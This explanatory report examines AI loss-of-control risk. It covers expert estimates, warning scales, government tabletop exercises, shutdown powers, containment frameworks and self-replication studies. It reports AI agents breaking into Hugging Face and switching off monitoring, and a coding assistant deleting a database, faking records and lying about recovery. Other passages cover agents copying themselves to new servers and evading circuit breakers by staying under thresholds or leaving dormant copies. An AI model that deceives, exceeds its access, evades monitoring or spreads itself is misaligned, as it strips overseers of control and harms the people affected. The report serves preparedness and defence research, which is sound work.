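People could refuse to trade with an AI system, but they would have to do so together. A technician who replaces a broken power supply cannot tell whose program runs on the server, and if one hosting company refuses a customer, another may accept them. If people could not remove a system, or were unwilling to accept the consequences of removing it, they might agree to share power with it. Carlsmith doubts this arrangement would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase its share.

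An AI system's dependence on human workers is a good reason to doubt that it would suddenly and deliberately exterminate people if it needed its servers afterwards. This dependence does not protect people from a system whose goal doesn't require it to keep running, or from one that gains influence while keeping them employed. The protection also shrinks as robots take over maintenance and manufacturing.

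### The sceptics' case and the evidence of 2026

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to change society about as gradually as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that people and organisations would remain in control, and that controlling AI would become a growing part of many jobs. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of a method, its use in products, and the spread of those products. He sees a big gap between models and products, and argues that a model's test results do not show whether a product is useful.

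If this is right, people will have time to notice problems and adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience over drastic measures. They think drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters much worse. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that control can reduce the risk enough without alignment.

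Slow adoption became less reassuring after the events of 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, and one of the two models involved was unreleased. Slow adoption limits the harm a product can do through its users, but it does not protect against a system that leaves its developer's test environment. The October agents switched off monitoring, which also makes it look riskier to rely on control without alignment.

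Much of the essay's case still stands. Nothing in 2026 showed that AI could run factories or power grids without people. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities. That forecast, in which people stay in control, could be right even if the chance of catastrophe were 5% or 20%, and a risk of that size would be worth preparing for.

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* questions whether AI could improve itself rapidly. The hypothesis is that an AI system could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until AI far exceeded human intelligence. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as research advances, and that the slowest part of the process limits the speed of the whole. To keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace, the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers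 by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Faster software would not remove the wait for experiments or new factories.

A UN scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the complexity of tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. This is evidence against the view that bottlenecks would soon stop progress. But steady doubling falls short of an intelligence explosion, in which the doubling times would keep getting shorter. The panel also said that shortages of energy and good data might slow growth, which supports Thorstad's argument. If he is right, the risk of a sudden takeover falls more than the total risk does, because Carlsmith's premises do not require an intelligence explosion.

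In 2019, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so machines would not have it unless people built it in. That may be true, but under instrumental convergence an AI needs only a goal to have a reason to seek power. The July agents sought access and allies because these helped with a test, so the objection is now a poor reason to expect that AI will not seek power. It is still a reason not to assume that AI would value power for its own sake.

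LeCun also argues that larger language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence, partly because they learn from text and lack a good understanding of the physical world. The UN panel's finding that AI has reached expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science makes this argument less reassuring. Agents that can hack and plan may be dangerous without matching people at everything. But whether AI could do the physical work a takeover requires remains a serious open question, because a system that cannot manage repairs or manufacturing would still need people.

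In Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?*, the Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun says that the scenario of AI quickly becoming too intelligent to control has not happened. He also suspects AI companies of exaggerating their systems' abilities to attract investment and influence regulation. Hinton, by contrast, says that companies have a financial interest in denying that AI will go rogue. Both motives are plausible, which is a reason to rely on outside investigations rather than on inferences from companies' motives.

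### Current estimates and how people reached them

Bengio and colleagues concluded in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI systems showed early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. They called the risk's likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous", as quoted in The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. The report came out in February, so its assessment of current abilities predates the most important incident, the Hugging Face attack five months later.

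The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief uses the companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and other research to assess the attack. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system.

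The panel gave no number partly because its July report included only findings with broad scientific consensus. Its co-chair Maria Ressa explained this rule to The National in *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Bengio, the other co-chair, said at the time that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, which would be true whether the risk were 1% or 50%. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

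Individuals have been more willing to give figures. Hinton has put the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, though he has also said of AI in ten years' time that "nobody really has a clue". Hindustan Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and put the risk of extinction over the same period at 10%. These are personal judgements, and the news reports describe no calculation behind them.

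Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The warning is about what agents could become able to do, not how likely they are to do it. Taking over the internet would meet the definition of loss of control if nobody could easily reverse it, but it would not necessarily kill many people or permanently disempower humanity.

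Surveys collect more opinions but do not solve the problem. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When the question asked about the same outcomes caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways those outcomes could happen, so its probability should not be higher. Different respondents may have answered the two versions, but the difference still suggests that a question's wording can affect estimates as much as evidence does.

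In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates moved little closer. The experts knew more about AI but may have entered the field because they worried about it. Superforecasters had a better record on questions whose answers are known within a few years, but that skill may not help them predict an event that has never happened.

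### Why the numbers are weak evidence

There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, so every estimate depends on an argument about how one might happen. The estimates also cover different events and periods. Hubinger's is for human deaths in one decade, Carlsmith's is for disempowerment over five decades, and Hinton's has no deadline, so averaging the three would not give the probability of any particular event.

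Many of the people who give estimates know each other and have read the same arguments. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company, and Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it. Five similar estimates from such a group may therefore provide little more evidence than one. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

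The risk also depends on what people do next. If governments respond to a high estimate with strict controls and no catastrophe follows, the estimate may have been wrong, or the controls may have worked. Amodei's warning is easier to test because it has a short deadline, between March and September 2027, but it also depends on people's response, since he made it conditional on companies failing to improve their safeguards. An uneventful year would refute it only if the safeguards had stayed much the same and researchers had found that agents still could not take over the internet.

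## Detecting a loss of control and deciding who may act

To respond to a loss of control, people need to notice it and find out whether an AI system is the cause, whether a person is directing it, and how far it has spread. No single company had all of this information during the Hugging Face attack. The victim noticed the break-in, but OpenAI had the records that identified the attackers.

An outage or a stolen password shows that something is wrong, but not what caused it. An attack that tries thousands of approaches at once suggests AI, but human criminals also use automated tools. Establishing whether a person is directing the AI is even harder. Investigators who recover a copy of the weights may be able to tell which model it is. But if the developer has published the weights, anyone could have started that copy, with any instructions. To measure how far the system has spread, investigators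 need data from the owner of every network it might have reached, and most of those owners are private companies.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Europe study, found that detecting a loss of control relies on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer, with few checks by outsiders. A model may behave differently in use than in tests, and people can modify an open model and run it where nobody monitors it.

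### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which RAND, the American research organisation that includes RAND Europe, gave the problem to people who might have to solve it. RAND ran the exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US President in a security crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. The mix varied a lot between groups. One had eight government staff and three principals, while another was mostly junior analysts.

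In the first turn, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

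Participants wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

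Threats and negotiation may work against a government, because it has leaders who can order an attack to stop, and territory and trade that it fears losing. A rogue AI may have nothing comparable to lose. Its copies may run on computers in friendly or neutral countries, and only the people who control those computers can easily switch them off. If Washington wrongly blamed Beijing for a rogue AI's attack, it could start a war with a country whose help it needed, while the AI's copies kept spreading. If it wrongly blamed a rogue AI for an attack by Beijing, American officials might share details of their defences with the attacker.

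In intermediate cases, a state might launch agents and then lose control of them, or criminals might direct a stolen model. Participants therefore wanted to know who owned the agents and, separately, whether the attack was an accident. A state that caused an accident might help end it if it could do so without admitting to an act of war.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. Participants named stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, the isolation of data centres that might be compromised, and plans to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. After the second turn they also wanted communications that the agents could not have compromised, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. Some thought civilians should destroy machines that could be dangerous, but others feared that civilians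 would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The exercise is good evidence of what officials would ask for, but it can't show whether any of it would work. Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but the designers had written the agents' worldwide spread into the scenario. After a week, the designers also told participants who was responsible, but a real government might have to act without ever being that sure.

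### Exercises with European officials

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards.

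People directed these attacks, so FlowGPT was not a rogue AI. But to act against its developer, the officials would have had to admit that they had backed a dangerous product, and they would have harmed a company they considered a national asset. They also could not reliably assess the model themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. They had some influence over the developer, but they lost this advantage when the open model appeared, because nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

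The American participants struggled to work out who was attacking them, while the Europeans debated whether they had a crisis at all. Shamir and colleagues conclude that governments should agree in advance when an AI incident becomes a national emergency. A year earlier, Somani and colleagues had found no clear thresholds for an emergency response to a loss of control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already urged the US government to define such thresholds. The two RAND Europe studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent, but the officials in the exercises experienced the lack of thresholds themselves.

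### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a scale that could help. It borrows a method that intelligence services developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. An indicator is a behaviour to look for, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The institute lists seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned
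- manipulating people, especially vulnerable ones
- deception
- avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that fitted the training but is wrong in new situations
- drifting away from aligned behaviour over time

The warning level depends on where such behaviour appears, how often, and in what combination.

| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
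| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in products, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two indicators together |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Failure of control and containment, with harm on a large scale |

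The levels are hard to apply to a single event. In one of the institute's own examples, a coding assistant deleted a company's database in 2025, created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The institute describes the case as isolated and quickly contained, which fits level 2. But it also finds signs of deception, self-preservation and scheming, and the presence of three indicators in one case is among the criteria for level 4. The Hugging Face attack is similarly hard to classify. The agents were in a test, which fits level 1, but they did measurable harm to a real company.

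The scale might work better as a summary of how the overall risk is changing. Even then, the institute warns that nobody may have thought to look for the relevant behaviour, that a system may already be in wide use by level 4, and that it may act faster than people can respond. When the institute published the scale in February 2026, it took no position on the current level and attached no actions to any level. A government that adopted the scale would still have to decide who must do what at each level.

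### False alarms and late responses

How much evidence responders need depends on what they plan to do. In money terms, acting is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the loss that acting now would prevent, and C is the cost of acting.

Suppose a company monitors 100,000 agent runs, and one agent is out of control. The monitor catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. It will raise about 101 alarms, about 100 of them false, so each alarm has roughly a 1% chance of being real. If a real case would cause $5 billion of damage, acting on one alarm is worth about $50 million on average. Staff should therefore stop the suspicious run immediately if that costs $10,000, but should not yet shut down a group of data centres at a cost of $200 million.

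An investigator then runs a second, independent check, which flags 95% of real cases and 5% of false alarms. About one real case and five false alarms remain, so the chance that any one alert is real rises to about 16%. Shutting down the data centres is now worth about $800 million, four times what it costs. But if the second check takes a day and the agent copies itself elsewhere in the meantime, the shutdown may prevent very little. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

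An early step that is reversible and does little harm can allow time for the investigation that a drastic step requires. Accusing China requires far better evidence than isolating a data centre, because a mistaken accusation could start a war, whereas isolating a data centre by mistake costs money and may interrupt services that people depend on. Staff also learn to ignore alarms that are often false. Two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff looked into an alert and let the test continue.

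### Who could order a shutdown

In the harder version of the wholesaler's case, the purchasing agent has copied its weights to rented servers in several countries. The model's developer can switch off the copies on its own computers, but it has no access to the rented ones. A cloud company can suspend the rented servers if it knows which customer is using them. A government can give orders to companies on its territory if the law allows it, but it has to ask other governments to deal with servers elsewhere. No international body can order all of these companies and governments to act.

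When a model exists only inside one company, the developer can act fastest and is usually the only one that knows enough to do so, but it also has the most to lose from stopping. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, proposes that governments prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly and temporarily restrict a system's operation, subject to court review. An automatic trigger would spare ministers the debate that delayed the European exercises, but it would need a more precise definition of an emergency than any of the warning levels provides.

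The Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded in September 2025 that the British government lacked the powers it would need in an AI disaster, TIME reported. The think tank wants an AI bill that would let ministers obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre grades cyberattacks by severity and rated 204 of 429 incidents "nationally significant" in its 2025 review, notes POST, Parliament's science office. The centre could presumably grade an attack by AI agents in the same way, but the grade would not give anyone the power to switch off a model.

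The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power is meant for products on the market and would do little against a copy on a stranger's server. The EU has more practice coordinating countries during a cyberattack. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* describes an exercise that tested the EU's revised plan for such crises against a simulated attack that halted ports and cross-border trains.

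Participants in all four runs of RAND's exercise doubted that the US government could shut down robots, vehicles and infrastructure on a large scale. Private companies own these systems, and many of the robots may come from abroad. Wasil and colleagues had earlier called for clearer responsibilities among federal agencies, since an AI emergency could involve several at once.

### Reporting duties

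A government can use emergency powers only if it hears about the emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in China, the EU and two American states. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the report |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
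| New York, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

The EU's code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models who don't sign it must show another way that they meet the AI Act's binding obligations. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives developers one less reason to stay silent. Short deadlines achieve little if the developer takes weeks to notice an incident, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal, and even two days is a long time if an agent can copy itself in minutes.

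Britain had no dedicated system for reporting AI incidents when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience called for one, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. The think tank wanted the system to coordinate urgent responses as well as collect reports.

On paper, China has the most detailed emergency framework of the four. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines for generative AI issued that September divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what companies should do before, during and after an emergency. But Zhang and colleagues think preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped, because the current rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security failures. China's main regulation on generative AI covers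 services offered to the public, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had not released.

### The US–China incident channel

Participants in every run of RAND's exercise wanted a private line to Beijing that officials had set up and used before the crisis. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House announced an agreement to create a similar channel after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026. The announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still spoke of an agreement to establish the channel. He expected a meeting in Shenzhen the following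 week to advance the wider dialogue on AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo says that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and would probably need to assign technical staff. He thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, OpenAI's agent would have set off an alert under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

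The channel could prevent the worst mistake in RAND's scenario, which is for one government to take a runaway system for an attack by the other. But a state that really had attacked could use the channel to blame a rogue AI. The receiving government would want evidence, such as logs of the agents' activity or a copy of the model. This evidence could reveal how the model works, which the sender would be reluctant to share with its main competitor. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

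## Containing and removing an AI system that is out of control

Responders with the authority to act still have to take steps in the right order. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, divides the work into containment, neutralisation and recovery. Containment stops the system from acting or spreading. Neutralisation removes the system and every copy that could restart it. Recovery repairs the damage caused by the AI and by the response. Security teams use a similar sequence against ordinary hackers.

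In the wholesaler's case, hosting companies could contain the purchasing agent by suspending its rented servers, and banks could help by blocking its payments. Investigators would then neutralise it by deleting its copies and their backups and cancelling its logins. To recover, the wholesaler would have to cancel unwanted orders and get its warehouses working again.

### What an AI system needs to keep running

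Gruetzemacher proposes containing AI by targeting the infrastructure it depends on. A practical advantage is that responders can cut power to a building without knowing the goals of the software running there. He names five kinds of infrastructure, ordered roughly from least to most harmful to shut down: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. An AI system would need all five to operate worldwide, but it could survive in one place with only some of them.

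He sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they interrupt. Each class has one set of measures for adversarial incidents, in which a system works against human control, and another for accidental ones, in which control fails because of how systems interact or how much people depend on them.

| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, at most a single facility | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, steps that need human approval |
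| 1 | Closure of groups of data centres, division or shutdown of networks, action with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, limits on computing power |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of their infrastructure |

He expects a big jump between Class 0 and Class 1, because a system that has got beyond one data centre is probably running in many. Class 1 also works only if the authorities can reach the computers running the system, so it would do little against copies on home computers or in a country that refuses to help.

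The lowest class fits poorly with the rest of the framework. It includes incidents that a developer can end easily, but under the 2026 definition, which the framework adopts, such incidents don't count as loss of control. The class is still useful in practice because responders may not know whether a small incident will stay small.

Gruetzemacher suggests using a more drastic class of measures once the damage to society exceeds roughly the harm that those measures would do. This keeps the response in proportion, but responders could act too late. If a shutdown would cost $100 billion and the damage doubles daily, the damage is only $12.5 billion three days before it reaches that threshold. Responders should compare the harm a measure would do with the damage it can still prevent.

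### Circuit breakers and escalation

A brief interruption may be enough to contain an accidental failure. Suppose two wholesalers' AI agents are bidding for the same shipment of rice, and each automatically offers 1% more than the other. Neither agent is trying to evade anyone, so the marketplace can stop the price from rising by suspending bidding, and staff can set a limit before bidding resumes. A circuit breaker suspends bidding automatically at a set threshold, which matters when the failure happens faster than people can react.

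Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, explains why such failures may be unavoidable. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex systems with little slack, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and operators may not understand what is happening in time to respond. Jackson expects fast AI agents to make these accidents a normal part of life.

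A rogue AI could adapt to a circuit breaker by learning the threshold and staying below it, or by waiting for the automatic reset. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes a series of increasingly severe measures. More senior officials authorise each successive measure, which stays in force until responders have verified that the threat is gone. He considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, since a false alarm could cut off a country's electricity.

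The stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows a circuit breaker at work. E-Mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, fell 5% in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 p.m. the circuit breaker at the exchange operator CME automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices stabilised.

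The pause targeted a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which investors leave with an exchange to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down further and trigger more orders. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting* explains that the exchange keeps accepting new orders during a pause, which gives buyers time to come in. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the SEC (2010), which regulates US stock markets, also dated the start of the rebound to the pause. The market took longer to recover fully, and for some time there were far fewer bids and offers than before the crash.

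A rogue AI would be much harder to halt in this way. CME ran the market for these futures and could stop trading on its own, but no company or government controls all the computers an AI could run on. Prices and orders gave the exchange a clear trigger, whereas warning signs in AI are harder to measure. The pause also worked because it gave other traders time to buy. Pausing a rogue AI would not bring in anyone with a similar incentive to correct it, and the AI could use the time to prepare for the restart.

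CME could also resume trading before anyone knew exactly what had happened. The official account, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came out almost five months later. Even for markets, five seconds may not always be enough. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

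Responders may not know whether a failure is accidental or adversarial. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started cooperating without anyone planning it, which looks accidental, but they also looked for ways around their restrictions, which looks adversarial. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the categories can overlap and that the distinction needs more work. A sensible compromise would be to let the circuit breaker trigger automatically but require a person to approve the reset. This would keep an adversarial AI contained, though it would prolong the interruption after an accidental failure.

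Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that a damaged or compromised breaker disconnects the system it protects. This design suits a test environment, where disconnection harms nobody, much better than a hospital's power supply.

### Why containment has to last until removal

Containment limits what a system can do, but may leave it intact. A server without electricity still has the model's weights on its disks, and may automatically restart the same programs when the power returns. If nothing else has changed, lifting containment restores nearly the same danger as before. This happened on a small scale at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents escaped again soon after the company rebuilt the compromised server. The danger could also be greater than before, because the system may have learned from its failed attempt and people may have used up their emergency supplies.

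A rogue AI could also prepare for containment by leaving dormant copies that restart once restrictions end. If it were still running inside a contained network, it might try to persuade or deceive the people removing it. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but warn that such ordinary safeguards may be insufficient. They advise developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Other researchers have proposed AI tools to search for the rogue system, but these remain hypothetical.

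One nearly certain method, according to Gruetzemacher, is to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected computers and networks. He doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was close to threatening humanity's survival, because replacing a country's network equipment would be enormously expensive.

### The chance of removing every copy

Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI system are running, and a search finds and deletes each one with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others. On average, 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 copies survive. The chance that none survives is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. If ten copies survive and their number doubles every day, there will be about 10,000 again after ten days.

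For a 99% chance of removing all 10,000 copies, the search can have only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing each copy (the miss rate m must satisfy (1 − m)^10,000 = 0.99). The table gives the chance of complete removal for other numbers of copies and miss rates.

| Copies | Misses 1 in 100 | Misses 1 in 1,000 | Misses 1 in 10,000 | Misses 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
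| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0 | 0.005% | 36.8% | 99.0% |

An early response therefore helps twice, because there are fewer copies to find and the search doesn't have to be as thorough.

These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that all 10,000 copies contain an identical file, and that a search for this file has a 99.9% chance of finding every copy and a 0.1% chance of finding none. The average number of copies remaining is still ten, but the chance of complete removal is now 99.9%.

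Repeating a search may also be less effective than the assumption of independence implies. If the ten surviving copies become 20 by the next day and the search runs again, that assumption gives an average of 0.02 remaining copies and a 98% chance that none remain. But the first search may have missed the survivors because they were on computers it could not examine, in which case the same search would miss them again. Investigators should therefore use a different method the second time.

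People could also remove the system without finding every copy at once. Suppose defenders repair the weaknesses that let it spread, and each surviving copy makes an average of only half a new copy before someone removes it. Ten survivors would then lead to an average of five new copies, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of about 20 copies, including the original ten, before the outbreak ended. This works only while the repairs hold and the searches continue.

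Scarce hardware makes removal easier. Suppose a large model can run only on a type of server so rare that at most 100 copies can exist. Investigators use sales records to find the servers, and inspect them so carefully that they miss only one copy in 10,000. The chance of complete removal is then 99%. Scarcity also limits growth, since ten copies would fill all 100 servers after fewer than four doublings.

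An advanced AI system needs special hardware to run, but its weights can be stored on an ordinary disk, where they do nothing that would attract attention. Controlling the servers that have this hardware would keep stored copies from running, even if nobody found them. This would work less well if the hardware became common or if smaller models became equally capable.

### How well AI systems can copy themselves

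The calculation assumes that an AI system can spread. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers four abilities that a system would need: obtaining its weights, running them on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping its access for long periods. In 2025, when given ten attempts, the best model succeeded at least half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but on the hardest versions of only nine. All the models failed a simulation of the identity check that banks and similar services use. A model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but AISI warns that passing them all would not prove that it can, because the tests cover each part of the process separately.

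Success rates on UK AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the abilities were improving only in controlled, simplified environments.

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a security research group, tested several of the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. In runs where the model did not refuse, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of such runs and GPT-5 in none, though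 GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of all its runs.

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download. The 81% is therefore evidence that Opus 4.6 can break into a vulnerable server and install a model there, but not that it could spread itself. A small Qwen model copied itself in 33% of runs. In one demonstration it also spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy making the next. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the start.

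Air and colleagues gave the agents easy conditions. Each server had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and the agents knew which server to attack. The servers also had enough graphics processors to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding servers that are suitable, reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to real-world spread. They did not test whether a copy could keep its access once someone tried to remove it.

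Within these limits, copies could multiply quickly. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every copy tried once an hour, a success rate of about 3% would be enough to double their number daily. Palisade also built a simulator in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of easy targets, so the researchers call the result an upper limit. But detection could be slow. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one doubling a day, ten copies would become about 10,000 in that time.

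All these results concern ability, because the researchers told the agents to replicate. The UK institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, looked for replication without direct instructions. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models in that study attempted it when they were under operational pressure and already had access to a group of servers. The two findings are compatible, because starting another copy on servers an agent already manages is much closer to ordinary work than breaking into a stranger's computer.

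Criminals could also direct an AI to spread. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents than about AI spreading by itself. The criminals might not be able to stop every copy. Responders would have the same trouble finding the copies whether a person or an AI had started them.

The evidence makes a swarm of small, moderately capable agents more plausible than rapid spread by the largest models, which need more hardware and whose weights developers guard. Developers have released more capable models since these tests, so the success rates are probably out of date. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped self-replication from the capability thresholds that require its stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer uses it to decide whether to release a model.

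### What a shutdown would do to people

Containing an AI by shutting down power or networks can kill people even if it works. Hospitals, water pumps and refrigerators need electricity, and food suppliers need working networks to take orders and payments. Gruetzemacher warns that a loss of digital infrastructure lasting days could severely disrupt supply chains, and that losing power would be the most dangerous. His main text warns that billions of people could suffer from disruption to medical care, food and water, but his summary says that a power shutdown could affect life-support equipment for billions, which is implausible if it means machines such as ventilators.

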